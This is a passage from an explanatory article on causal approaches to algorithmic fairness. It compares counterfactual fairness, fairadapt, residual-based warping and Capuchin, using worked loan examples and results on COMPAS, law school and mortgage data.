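A common cause can also come from the previous generation. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) mention in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a mother's race is a cause of her child's race. If the mother's race also affects the family's wealth, then deleting the arrows that start at the child's race leaves the child's race and wealth connected through the mother. They propose treating the mother's race as a protected attribute too. In a FiND world, the analyst would then also delete its effects on wealth.

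The other possibility is selection, which happens when the data cover only some people. Suppose half of blue people and half of green people are young. If older blue people are two-thirds as likely as younger ones to apply for a loan, 60% of blue applicants will be young. If younger green people are two-thirds as likely as older ones to apply, 40% of green applicants will be young. The lender's data then match the age example, although group and age are unrelated in the population.

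Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the first two assumptions together amount to treating group membership as if it were randomly assigned, as in a drug trial. Their example is a dataset of law school applicants, with sex as the protected attribute. Under the assumptions, if the men who applied had been born female, they would look just like the women who applied, and all of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance test. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, and note that it would have been plainly false in the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone there had they been born female.

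Sex at birth is close to random in a whole population, so the assumption is reasonable there. It usually fails in a dataset of applicants, because sex can influence who applies. Fawkes and colleagues think the assumption is much less reasonable for race, even in a whole population.

Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that a graph of the observed variables may not describe the data if there are hidden common causes or selection. Still, their graph for real mortgage applications treats applicants' age and gender as unrelated to race, the protected attribute. The transformation leaves both unchanged, so any age difference between Black and white applicants remains in the transformed data.

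### How counterfactual fairness differs

The FiND world resembles counterfactual fairness, an older idea introduced by Kusner and colleagues. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Counterfactual fairness imagines changing the person's group while keeping the real causal relations, whereas the FiND world changes those relations and leaves the person's group as it is.

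Suppose being blue adds $10,000 to a person's debt, and a blue borrower owes $30,000. To run the test, the analyst first infers the part of the debt that is not due to the group, which is $20,000. The analyst then switches the borrower's group to green and recomputes everything the group affects, which gives a debt of $20,000. A model that uses recorded debt would have $30,000 as its input in one case and $20,000 in the other, so its predictions could differ. A model that uses only the inferred $20,000 makes the same prediction in both cases and passes, as does any model that uses only variables the group does not affect.

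In a FiND world with green as the reference, the same borrower stays blue and has a debt of $20,000. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl point out that predictions from transformed features are therefore also counterfactually fair.

The two approaches differ in the outcomes they use. Kusner and colleagues train and test their models on recorded outcomes. In data on 21,790 US law students, they predicted first-year grades, which they believe to be biased by race and sex. A model with all features had a root mean squared error of 0.873. Their two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, so fairness appeared to reduce accuracy somewhat. The FiND approach would transform the grades too, and measure errors against the transformed grades.

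Kusner and colleagues argued that if group and outcome are associated, a lender should not base decisions on that outcome but should aim for the closest substitute that the group does not affect. The substitute is independent of the group by construction, which makes the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity "irrelevant". This is essentially the FiND argument that Leininger and colleagues made eight years later. Both arguments assume that nothing affects both group and outcome, which Kusner and colleagues expect to hold for demographic attributes.

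### Does counterfactual fairness imply demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm that satisfies either counterfactual fairness or demographic parity also satisfies the other, or needs only a trivial change to do so. If they were right, a lender could replace a difficult causal test with a simple count of the flags in each group.

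Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He draws three causal graphs in which a predictor can be counterfactually fair, and only one of them guarantees demographic parity. Parity can fail, for example, when the predictor uses a variable that is associated with the group but not affected by it, such as age in the example above. Flagging young borrowers is counterfactually fair because switching a borrower's group would not change their age, but it flags 60% of blue borrowers and 40% of green ones.

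Leininger and colleagues cite Silva's paper and present this as a key difference between counterfactual fairness and the FiND world, which guarantees fairness between groups. But the guarantee comes from their assumption that nothing else links group and age. Under that assumption, flagging the young would satisfy demographic parity without any transformation. If something else does link group and age, the FiND world does not guarantee demographic parity either.

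Counterfactual fairness can match group fairness criteria, depending on how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023) work out three cases in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They assume that nothing affects both the group and the other variables, and that the group does not affect the outcome, so any association between them is an artifact of the data.

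| Source of the association | Example | Criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Race affects whether police record a crime but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the outcome | A dataset covers only people who had lab tests, which are more common among the sick and the wealthy | Equal error rates |
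| Selection that depends on the features | A bank has data only on its own customers, whose finances and group influenced their choice of bank | Sufficiency |

In each case, counterfactual fairness implies one of the criteria. The others can still conflict with that criterion on the recorded outcomes, because those outcomes do not change.

Silva also shows that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose that debts follow a bell curve in each group, and a model scores borrowers by how many standard deviations their debt is above or below their group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But a blue borrower who is one standard deviation above the blue average might not have been one above the green average if they had been green. That depends on the correlation between the debts a person would have as a blue borrower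 and as a green one. If the correlation is 1, the borrower's position would be the same, but if it is 0, we can't infer their position in one group from their position in the other. We can't measure this correlation with any dataset, because nobody belongs to both groups.

The four criteria compare groups, so the derivation for the FiND world works for any value of this correlation, but claims about a particular borrower depend on that value. Two transformations can therefore produce the same base rates and fairness results and still assign different debts and outcomes to the same borrower. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker accept this limit and call their method "quasi-individual".

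## How are the transformed data made?

A causal graph shows which variables the protected attribute affects, but not how much debt a particular blue borrower would have in the FiND world, where group membership has no effect. Leininger and colleagues use two methods to fill in these values, and both assume that people keep their rank. For example, a blue borrower whose debt exceeds that of 80% of comparable blue borrowers is assigned the debt that exceeds that of 80% of comparable green borrowers.

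### The fairadapt algorithm

Plečko and Meinshausen (2020), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, introduced the older method, fairadapt, along with a software package of that name. It needs a causal graph, a dataset and a reference group (which they call the baseline). With green as the reference, it works as follows:

1. Set everyone's group to green.
2. List the variables that the group affects, with causes before their effects. In the loan graph, debt and credit amount come before failure to repay. Age stays as it is, because the group does not affect it.
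3. For the first variable on the list, find each blue borrower's quantile, meaning the share of blue borrowers with the same causes (here, the same age) who have a lower value.
4. Replace the value with the one at the same quantile among green borrowers whose causes match the borrower's transformed causes.
5. Do the same for the next variable, and finish with the outcome.

Suppose that among 30-year-olds, debts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group. The blue mean is $30,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, and the green mean is $25,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000. A blue 30-year-old who owes $34,200 is 0.84 standard deviations above the blue mean, which is the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile of the green distribution is 25,000 + 0.84 × 4,000, or about $28,400, which becomes the borrower's debt in the transformed data.

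Blue borrowers' debts fall by different amounts, rather than all by the $5,000 difference between the means. This borrower's debt falls by $5,800, while that of a blue borrower who owes $20,000 falls by $3,000, to $17,000. Green borrowers keep their recorded debts.

### Variables further down the graph

Now suppose the lender's graph also contains savings, with arrows from group and from debt. For blue borrowers, average savings are $24,000 minus half the debt, with a standard deviation of $2,000. For green borrowers, they are $26,000 minus half the debt, with a standard deviation of $3,000.

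The borrower who owes $34,200 has $5,900 in savings. Blue borrowers with that debt have average savings of $6,900, so this one is half a standard deviation below average, at the 31st percentile. The algorithm then looks up the 31st percentile among green borrowers who owe $28,400, the transformed debt. Their average savings are $11,800, and half a standard deviation below that is $10,300.

The borrower's savings have therefore risen by $4,400, of which $1,500 is due to the arrow from group to savings and $2,900 to the lower debt. Causes have to come before effects in the list because the algorithm would have left out the $2,900 if it had used the recorded debt in the last step.

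Plečko and Meinshausen give a real example from the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. Their graph has arrows from race to juvenile offenses and prior offenses, and from juvenile offenses to prior offenses. These are five non-white men, all aged 30, before and after the transformation:

| | Juvenile felonies | Other juvenile offenses | Prior offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 |
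| Second man | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 5 |
| Third man | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 |
| Fourth man | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 11 |
| Fifth man | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 15 → 9 |

The fourth man has more prior offenses than the third before the transformation but fewer after it. The algorithm ranked his 20 offenses among people with similar juvenile records, then looked up that rank among white defendants with no juvenile felonies. Chance may also have played a part, because the algorithm transforms counts partly at random.

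In practice nobody knows the distributions, so the software must estimate them. By default, fairadapt uses quantile regression forests, which are collections of decision trees that estimate a variable's whole distribution for people with given values of its causes. It can also use a linear method or a neural network. Plečko and Meinshausen generally recommend the forests, partly because the linear method did not remove all of the group's effect in a simulation with curved relationships.

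### Residual-based warping

Estimating a whole distribution for every age takes a lot of data. Bothmann and colleagues avoid this in the method they built for their rank-preserving interventional distributions. For debt, with green as the reference, it has five steps:

1. Train one model to predict debt from age among blue borrowers and another among green borrowers.
2. Compute each borrower's residual, which is the recorded debt minus the prediction of the model for their own group.
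3. Find the rank of each blue borrower's residual among all blue residuals.
4. Take the green residual with the same rank.
5. Add it to the green model's prediction for the borrower's age.

The blue model predicts a debt of $30,000 for the borrower who owes $34,200, so the residual is $4,200. If blue residuals have a standard deviation of $5,000 at every age, it is again at the 80th percentile. The green residual at that percentile is about $3,400, and adding it to the green prediction of $25,000 gives $28,400, as before.

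The two methods give different answers when the spread of debts varies with age. Suppose that older blue borrowers' debts vary more, so that blue residuals across all ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $6,000. A residual of $4,200 is then at the 76th percentile, and the borrower's debt becomes $27,800. fairadapt would still compare the borrower with blue 30-year-olds and arrive at $28,400, if it estimated their distribution well. Plečko and Meinshausen warn that forests may do worse when the spread is uneven, so fairadapt may not have this advantage with its default settings.

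The methods are also based on different hypothetical changes. fairadapt computes a "fair twin", the same person with their group changed to the reference group. Bothmann and colleagues point to philosophers' objections to the idea of intervening on someone's race or gender, and they intervene only on the variables that the group affects. Both methods still calculate debt the same way, by looking up a blue borrower's rank in the green distribution.

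### Yes-or-no variables

Failure to repay is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't give each borrower an exact rank. Suppose blue borrowers with the debt and savings in our example have a 60% risk of failing to repay, and green borrowers with the transformed debt and savings have a 24% risk. We can imagine that every borrower has a hidden rank between 0% and 100%, and that these blue borrowers fail to repay if they are in the top 60% of ranks, and these green borrowers if they are in the top 24%.

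If the blue borrower repaid, their rank is in the bottom 40%. Those ranks also lead to repayment in the green group, so the outcome stays the same. If the borrower failed, their rank could be anywhere in the top 60%, and only 24/60, or 40%, of those ranks lead to failure in the green group. fairadapt therefore randomly keeps the failure with a probability of 40% or changes it to a repayment with a probability of 60%.

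If the lender had no features, the blue risk would be 50% and the green risk 30%. Each of the 500 blue failures would have a 60% chance of remaining a failure, so about 200 would become repayments.

Plečko and Meinshausen's algorithm uses random draws, though they also considered averages. In their example, half of the reference group and 40% of the other group have a yes-or-no feature. To equalize the shares, one in six of the people in the other group who lack the feature must gain it, and the algorithm picks them at random. If everyone who lacked it got the average value of 1/6 instead, they would all look alike, and rounding would turn their values back into 0.

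As a result, two blue borrowers with identical records can get different outcomes, and running the algorithm again produces a different dataset. The reference group does not face this randomness. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that this unequal treatment may be acceptable as positive discrimination when the reference group is the advantaged one. They also describe a way to share the randomness between the groups, which is to transform the data twice, using each group as the reference once, train a model on each version, and average the two predicted risks.

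Bothmann and colleagues' method makes no random draws. Its models predict the probability of failure, and a borrower's residual is the outcome minus that probability. A borrower with a predicted risk of 60% has a residual of +0.4 after failing and −0.6 after repaying. The remaining steps are the same as for debt and produce a score between −1 and 2. The method uses this score unchanged to calculate other variables that depend on it. To get a label for training, the analyst cuts the scores at a threshold.

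Under this formula, the method needs features that vary. Without any features, all 500 blue failures have a residual of +0.5 and share the top rank. The top green residual is +0.7, so each blue failure gets a score of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. Every blue repayer likewise gets a score of 0, so no label changes and the blue base rate remains at 50%.

With a feature such as exact income, few residuals are tied. The 200 blue failures with the smallest residuals then have ranks between 50% and 70%, where the green borrowers repaid. Most of these 200 will get low scores and become repayments, unless their risk would be high even in the green group. Since a small residual after a failure means a high predicted risk, the method mostly changes the outcomes of blue borrowers whose failure was easiest to predict. fairadapt instead changes outcomes at random among borrowers with the same record.

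### New applicants

Once the lender has transformed its past data, it can train a model. When someone new applies, the lender needs the estimated distributions again, because the model takes transformed features as input. The lender transforms the applicant's debt, credit amount and savings in the same order as before and enters the results into the model. There is no outcome to transform yet.

Both methods require the lender to know the applicant's group at this point. If two 30-year-olds each owe $34,200, the model receives a debt of $28,400 for the blue applicant and $34,200 for the green one. Bothmann and colleagues leave the protected attribute out of the prediction model, but the warping step before it still depends on the attribute. A lender that is not allowed to ask about group membership, or to use the answer, cannot apply either method to new applicants. With fairadapt, a blue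 applicant's prediction can also depend on a random draw if one of the features is a yes-or-no variable.

Plečko and Meinshausen recommend two ways to train the model. The lender can train it on transformed features and transformed outcomes. Alternatively, it can train the model on the recorded data with group as an input, then enter every applicant's transformed features with the group set to green. The second way works because the model learns from actual green borrowers how their features relate to repayment. The two ways performed similarly in their simulations.

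### What the lender can check

The lender can check whether the distributions of debts, savings and outcomes, separately and in combination, match between blue borrowers' transformed data and green borrowers' data among people of the same age. The best test uses borrowers whose data did not go into the estimates. The lender could also train a model to guess the group from the transformed records. Among people of the same age, the model should do no better than chance.

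No such check can show that people would keep their ranks, because nobody belongs to both groups. Suppose a different method reversed the ranks, giving the blue borrower at the 80th percentile the debt at the green group's 20th percentile, $21,600. The transformed blue debts would still have a mean of $25,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000, and every comparison between the groups would give the same result.

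Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested, even in principle, but offer reasons for making it. Matching ranks minimizes the average distance between old and new values, and it keeps people with the same causes in their original order. And if a person's rank reflects effort or circumstances unrelated to the group, it seems unfair to take a high rank away.

The last reason is weaker when discrimination affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose a broker steered one blue borrower into an expensive loan because of their group, so they owe $34,000 instead of $24,000. Another blue borrower owes $33,000 for reasons unrelated to the group. Without the steering, the first borrower would owe less than the second. A transformation that keeps their ranks changes the debts to $28,200 and $27,400, so the first still owes more.

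### What survives if the ranks are wrong

Plečko and Meinshausen prove that a model that uses only transformed features satisfies demographic parity even if the rank assumption is false. Within each group, ranks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so looking them up in the green distribution gives the green distribution back, no matter which person holds which rank.

The same argument covers the features and the outcome together, so the joint condition for all four criteria also holds on transformed data. What fails is the claim about individuals:

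| | People would keep their ranks | People would not keep their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | holds | holds |
| All four criteria, on transformed outcomes | hold | hold |
| Each person would get the same prediction in either group | holds | can fail |

The last row holds in full only if the variables are continuous. With yes-or-no variables, a person has the same chance of each prediction in either group, but the prediction itself can vary with the random draw. Every row also requires a correct graph and the causal assumptions behind the FiND world. Plečko and Meinshausen see the need to rule out hidden common causes as their method's biggest limitation.

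They also examine graphs with a single feature, where the analyst accepts some of the group's influence as fair and leaves the affected variable unchanged. If the group affects the feature only through the outcome, and the analyst accepts the recorded outcome as fair, a model that uses only the feature has equal error rates. If the group affects the outcome only through the feature, and the analyst accepts the feature as fair, a perfectly estimated risk score satisfies sufficiency. In both cases fairadapt does not change the data, so a wrong assumption about ranks does no harm, but each case guarantees only one criterion.

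### Capuchin

In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) take a different causal approach, which does not need a complete causal graph. The analyst only sorts the variables into admissible ones, through which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the outcome, and inadmissible ones. In US census data on income, for example, they treat education, occupation and working hours as admissible and marital status as inadmissible.

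Their system, Capuchin, then inserts and deletes rows in the training data until the outcome is independent of the group and the inadmissible variables among people with the same admissible values. Suppose debt is the lender's only admissible variable, and 60 of 100 blue borrowers with high debt failed to repay, compared with 40 of 100 green ones. Capuchin could delete 10 of the blue borrowers who failed to repay and insert 10 who repaid, then do the reverse for the green borrowers, so that 50 of 100 in each group failed to repay.

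The simplest version of Capuchin applies Kamiran and Calders' reweighing formula separately to each set of people with the same admissible values. Another version searches for the smallest number of insertions and deletions. This search is computationally hard in general, but Capuchin can work on each set separately, and it took at most 40 seconds on the datasets that Salimi and colleagues tested.

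Capuchin does not change anyone's debt, and it does not transform test data or new applicants' data. The lender does not need to know an applicant's group, because a model that fits the repaired data well does not use it. The groups still differ in debt. If 60% of blue borrowers and 30% of green borrowers have high debt, and in both groups 50% of people with high debt and 20% of people with low debt fail to repay, the base rates are 38% and 29%. Equal error rates and equal PPVs therefore still conflict, even on the repaired data.

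## What did the experiments show, and on which outcomes?

Leininger and colleagues tested fairadapt and residual-based warping on simulated borrowers and on real mortgage applications. In both studies they transformed the test data as well as the training data and compared each model's predictions with the transformed outcomes. The published fairness scores therefore do not show how the models would perform on recorded outcomes.

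The models were gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The main results come from models trained without a fairness penalty.

They report fairness as 1 minus the gap between the groups. If the selection rates are 45% and 35%, the score for demographic parity is 0.90. They measure predictive performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with outcome 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen person with outcome 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

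### The simulated borrowers

The simulation uses the loan graph. Each of 25 runs generated 10,000 borrowers, half in each group, in two versions: a "real" one with every arrow in the graph, and a FiND one in which everyone follows the reference group's rules. Leininger and colleagues applied each method to the real version, then trained and tested a separate model on each of the four datasets:

| Data for training and testing | Selection rate | FPR | FNR | PPV | AUC |
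|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| True FiND world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |

Like COMPAS, the model trained on recorded data had nearly equal PPVs but very different false positive rates, which were 22 points apart. Both transformations cut that gap to 3 or 4 points and reduced the gap in selection rates from 17.5 points to about 2. The PPVs moved slightly further apart.

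The true FiND world does not score exactly 1, because each run tests on only 2,000 borrowers and chance produces gaps of about a point. The transformed data leave gaps of up to 3.6 points, so they approximate the FiND world closely but not perfectly.

The AUC hardly changes, but the two values are measured on different outcomes, so they do not show that fairness was achieved without a loss of predictive performance. The 0.887 is how well one model ranks borrowers by recorded failures, and the 0.893 is how well another ranks them by warped failures. In the paper that introduced warping, Bothmann and colleagues warn against comparing such figures to decide which model is better, as the models are "merely modeling different worlds".

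### When equal base rates were not enough

That earlier paper has a larger simulation, with 1,000 runs and gender as the protected attribute. Women are 31% of the borrowers, and outcome 1 means a good credit risk. An appendix gives the ratio of the women's rate to the men's on each criterion, where 1 means equality:

| Data | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
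| Warping, men as reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| fairadapt, men as reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Warping, women as reference | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| fairadapt, women as reference | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

The fourth row is a less extreme version of the coin example. The selection rates match, and the ratios imply that the base rates match too. Yet among people with a transformed outcome of 0, the model wrongly rates women as good risks 1.44 times as often as men. The criterion failed on the transformed outcomes even though the causal graph was correct in this test.

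A likely cause is that warping mostly changes the outcomes that were easiest to predict, which can make the relabeled group's outcomes more predictable than the other group's. The model was more accurate for men, whose data had been warped. Bothmann and colleagues recommend warping the smaller group toward the larger one, which avoided the problem in this experiment.

They also tried both methods on 1,000 German credit records, testing on 200. They checked whether five ratios, the four above and overall accuracy, were close to 1. The ordinary model passed one check, and deleting gender raised this to three. fairadapt passed four and warping passed all five. With only about 60 women in the test set, a difference of one or two checks could easily be due to chance.

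Bothmann and colleagues say that such ratios can neither prove nor disprove that their method works, because they think the classical criteria do not express a clear concept of fairness. They put more weight on whether warping recovers each person's rank in the FiND world. Rankings after warping correlated at 0.89 with the true FiND rankings, compared with 0.81 for fairadapt. But the simulation used the same random seed for both worlds, so people probably kept roughly the same ranks by design, which is not guaranteed in real data.

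### The mortgage applications

For the second study, Leininger and colleagues used 2022 home loan applications from Wisconsin, which lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They kept 83,808 applications from Black and non-Hispanic White applicants. Only 5.2% of the applicants, about 4,360, were Black.

The outcome is 1 if the lender approved the loan, so a positive prediction is good news for the applicant. Lenders approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The assumed graph lets race affect the loan amount, the purpose of the loan, the debt-to-income ratio and the decision, while age and gender are confounders. White applicants are the reference group, so only Black applicants' data change:

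| | White applicants | Black applicants, recorded | Black applicants, fairadapt | Black applicants, warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 67.9% | 48.6% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Loan is for buying a home | 39.0% | 34.7% | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| High debt-to-income ratio | 62.9% | 70.2% | 66.5% | 62.9% |

The largest change is in the outcome. Of the roughly 2,240 Black applicants whom lenders refused, about 840 become approved on balance, or three in eight. The results on each dataset's own outcomes were:

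| Data for training and testing | Selection rate | FPR | FNR | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

On recorded data, the model fails all four criteria by 11 to 19 points. After either transformation, no gap exceeds 2.5 points. The study used a single split of the data and tested on a fifth of it, which included about 870 Black applicants. A selection rate based on 870 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the remaining gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

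### Does the check show that the transformation worked?

Nobody can observe the FiND world for real mortgages, so Leininger and colleagues propose a check, which the published version of their paper calls appFiND. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on recorded data with a penalty for unequal average predictions, and find the smallest penalty that brings the gap below 1 point.
2. Train 11 models, with penalties rising in equal steps from zero to that level.
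3. Measure each model's AUC on recorded test data and on transformed test data.

Demographic parity holds in the FiND world, so a model that comes closer to parity should predict FiND outcomes better. If the AUC on the transformed data rises as the penalty increases, the researchers conclude that the data approximate the FiND world.

In the simulation, as the penalty increased, the AUC fell on recorded data but rose on the true FiND data and both kinds of transformed data. The mortgage data showed the same pattern. Raising the parity score from about 0.80 to 1.00 lowered the AUC slightly on recorded outcomes, while raising it from 0.85 to 1.00 increased the AUC slightly on transformed outcomes. Leininger and colleagues attribute the small size of these changes to the small share of Black applicants.

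However, a relabeling with no causal basis can pass the same check. Suppose half of each group in the lender's data has high debt, which adds 16 percentage points to the risk of failing to repay. The risk is 58% for blue borrowers with high debt and 42% for those with low debt. For green borrowers, it is 38% and 22%. One model ranks people by these four risks, and another, which has a strong parity penalty, ranks them by debt alone.

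Now suppose the lender holds a lottery among the 500 blue borrowers who failed and relabels 200 of them as having repaid. Both base rates are then 30%, and the AUCs are:

| Test outcomes | Model without penalty | Model with parity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Relabeled by lottery | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Enforcing parity lowers the AUC on recorded outcomes and raises it on the lottery's outcomes, which is the pattern the check is designed to detect. After the lottery, group membership does not predict the outcome. The model without a penalty still ranks every blue borrower as riskier than every green one, which only adds noise that the penalty removes.

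The relabeling would have failed this check if the lottery had decided everyone's outcome, because no model could then have beaten 0.5 and the penalty would not have helped. The check can detect a transformation that destroys the link between features and outcomes or leaves the groups clearly unequal. It cannot show that the method relabeled the right people or that discrimination caused the difference it removed.

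Leininger and colleagues also compare the groups' distributions after the transformation, but the lottery would also pass that test. The simulation gives stronger support because its results can be compared with the true FiND data, which are not available for the mortgages.

### The same mortgages with recorded outcomes

The recorded approval rates constrain any model that approves both groups of applicants at the same rate. Leininger and colleagues do not report how many applicants their models approved, but suppose a model approves 67% of each group, close to the transformed approval rates. Lenders approved only 48.6% of Black applicants, so at most 48.6/67 = 72.5% of the Black applicants whom the model approves can have a recorded approval. The rest, at least 18.4% of all Black applicants, must be people whom lenders refused. Since lenders refused 51.4%, the model's FPR for Black applicants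 is at least 18.4/51.4, or 36%.

For White applicants, the same arithmetic allows a PPV of 100% and an FPR of 0%. The limits for Black applicants would be tighter if the model approved more people. At 80% approval, their PPV could be at most 61%, and their FPR would be at least 61%.

These are limits for a model that ranks applicants perfectly, and a real model would be far from them. Suppose instead that the signal (TPR − FPR) is 0.3 in both groups, which is about the most a model with an AUC of 0.71 can achieve if its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

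| Measured on recorded outcomes | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| FPR | 47% | 52% | 6 points |
| FNR | 23% | 18% | 6 points |
| PPV | 78% | 60% | 18 points |

This hypothetical model has smaller gaps in selection rates and error rates than the model trained on recorded data, but a larger gap in PPV. The transformation could improve three of the criteria even on recorded outcomes, but it could not satisfy all four. The gap in error rates equals the 19-point difference in base rates multiplied by the signal. It is small here because the model predicts poorly, and it would grow with more informative features.

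Leininger and colleagues would reject recorded outcomes as the standard because, they argue, the records carry the bias that the transformation is meant to remove. Good performance on the records is therefore no reason to prefer them. In their view, only a model trained and tested on transformed data can be evaluated meaningfully. This argument depends on the claim that bias produced the difference in approval rates.

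This study also differs from the loan example in its outcome, which is the lender's decision, and the data do not show who repaid. A "false positive" is someone the model approves but a lender refused, and that person might have repaid. A lower PPV for Black applicants therefore does not mean that more of their loans would default, and changing 840 refusals to approvals does not show whether those applicants would repay.

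### How much the adjustment changes for each person

In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues measure how much each person's prediction changes, which a fairness score for a whole group does not show. A person's privilege score is their prediction from a model trained on recorded data, minus the prediction that a model trained on transformed data makes from their transformed features. A negative score means the person would do better in the fair world. Amina, the invented mortgage applicant, has a score of 0.30 − 0.97 = −0.67.

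They also split the score into parts. In Amina's case, −0.25 comes from the effect of gender on her field of study and −0.12 from its effect on whether she has a leadership role. The remaining −0.30 comes from replacing the model trained on recorded data with the one trained on transformed data. To find the first two parts, they remove the arrows from gender one at a time, in every possible order, and average the resulting changes in the prediction.

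They calculated scores for 2022 mortgage applications in three places, with race coded as White or non-white:

| | Approved, White / non-white | Gap | Average score of non-white applicants, warping | Average score, fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 70.7% / 46.7% | 24.0 points | −24.9 points | −24.3 points |
| Wisconsin | 83.7% / 73.4% | 10.3 points | −10.2 points | −10.9 points |
| New York County | 83.2% / 79.5% | 3.7 points | −3.9 points | −3.7 points |

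The average score nearly equals the gap in recorded approval rates, which we can calculate without a causal model. We should expect this from a method that raises one group's approval rate to the other's. Bothmann and colleagues read the averages as evidence that racial bias is more than twice as strong in Louisiana as in Wisconsin, but the averages would be much the same if the gaps had another cause.

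In Wisconsin, the changes to features add 2 points to the average score, and the change of model subtracts 12. So nearly all of the improvement in non-white applicants' predictions comes from relabeling outcomes rather than from giving them different debts or loan amounts. Bothmann and colleagues suggest that this reflects direct discrimination or factors missing from the data.

Their law school data gave a different result. Among 22,407 students, 95.9% of non-Black students and 77.8% of Black students passed the bar exam. Black students' average score was −14.9 points, of which −11.1 came from the effect of race on their law school admission test scores. The transformed features accounted for most of the result on this data.

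Warping and fairadapt can give individuals very different scores even when the methods' averages match. One in 20 non-white applicants in Wisconsin scored below −45 points under warping and below −24 under fairadapt. None of the six applicants with the lowest scores under warping is among the lowest six under fairadapt.

The lowest score under warping belongs to a non-white man who applied for a $5,000 loan and had a high debt-to-income ratio. The transformation left his features almost unchanged, yet his predicted chance of approval rose from 18% to 99%, probably because warping relabels the most predictable refusals.

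In simulations, where the true scores are known, the errors of both methods averaged about zero across 50 datasets of 1,000 people, but a typical error for one person was around 10 points. The 90% confidence intervals were about 29 points wide and contained the true score roughly 97% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Larger datasets should make the estimates more precise, but they cannot establish which method describes a person correctly.

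The Wisconsin figures also show that recorded outcomes depend on the analyst's choices. Both papers use the state's 2022 HMDA data, but the approval rate for White applicants is 83.7% in *Privilege Scores*, which has 165,004 applications, and 67.9% in the study by Leininger and colleagues. Both reduce the eight possible results of an application to approved or not approved. The difference in rates suggests that they selected applications differently or counted different results as approvals.

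### Tests with other outcomes

*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025), a later causal pre-processing method, transforms only the training data, because a deployed model will receive unmodified records. It uses Capuchin's distinction between admissible and inadmissible variables. It estimates the relationships that should remain in a fair world and generates new training records from them, without requiring a causal graph.

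On a US census dataset of 196,130 people, CausalPre reduced the study's measure of discrimination by 59% to 77%, depending on the kind of model, while the AUC on unmodified test data fell by less than 0.7%. Two versions of Capuchin did worse, often removing so much information that the resulting models predicted less well than models trained without the sensitive and inadmissible columns.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a rival method, OTClean, with and without changes to the test data. On COMPAS, the version that changed the test data had the higher AUC. The experiment is small, but it shows why results from transformed test data should be interpreted with care.

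The study measured discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible values. This measure does not use outcomes, so the study does not show what happened to error rates or PPVs. The study also did not include fairadapt or warping.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, takes another approach, using a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The models were trained on the biased labels. When they were tested on those labels too, fairer models were less accurate. On the unbiased labels, fairness and accuracy rose together, and the methods that had done best on the biased labels did worse.

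Leininger and colleagues found the same reversal with their check, but here the unbiased labels came with the dataset, not from the method being tested. This result is therefore better evidence that accuracy on biased records can be misleading.

Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to discrimination. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment with celebrity photographs, whose original labels for features such as a slightly open mouth were inconsistent. When tested on corrected labels, a network trained on corrected labels had an F1 score, which combines PPV and TPR, 10% higher than one trained on the originals.

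Researchers could test fairadapt and warping directly on datasets like these by applying each method to the biased labels and counting how many people's resulting labels match their unbiased ones.

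## When are transformed outcomes the better standard?

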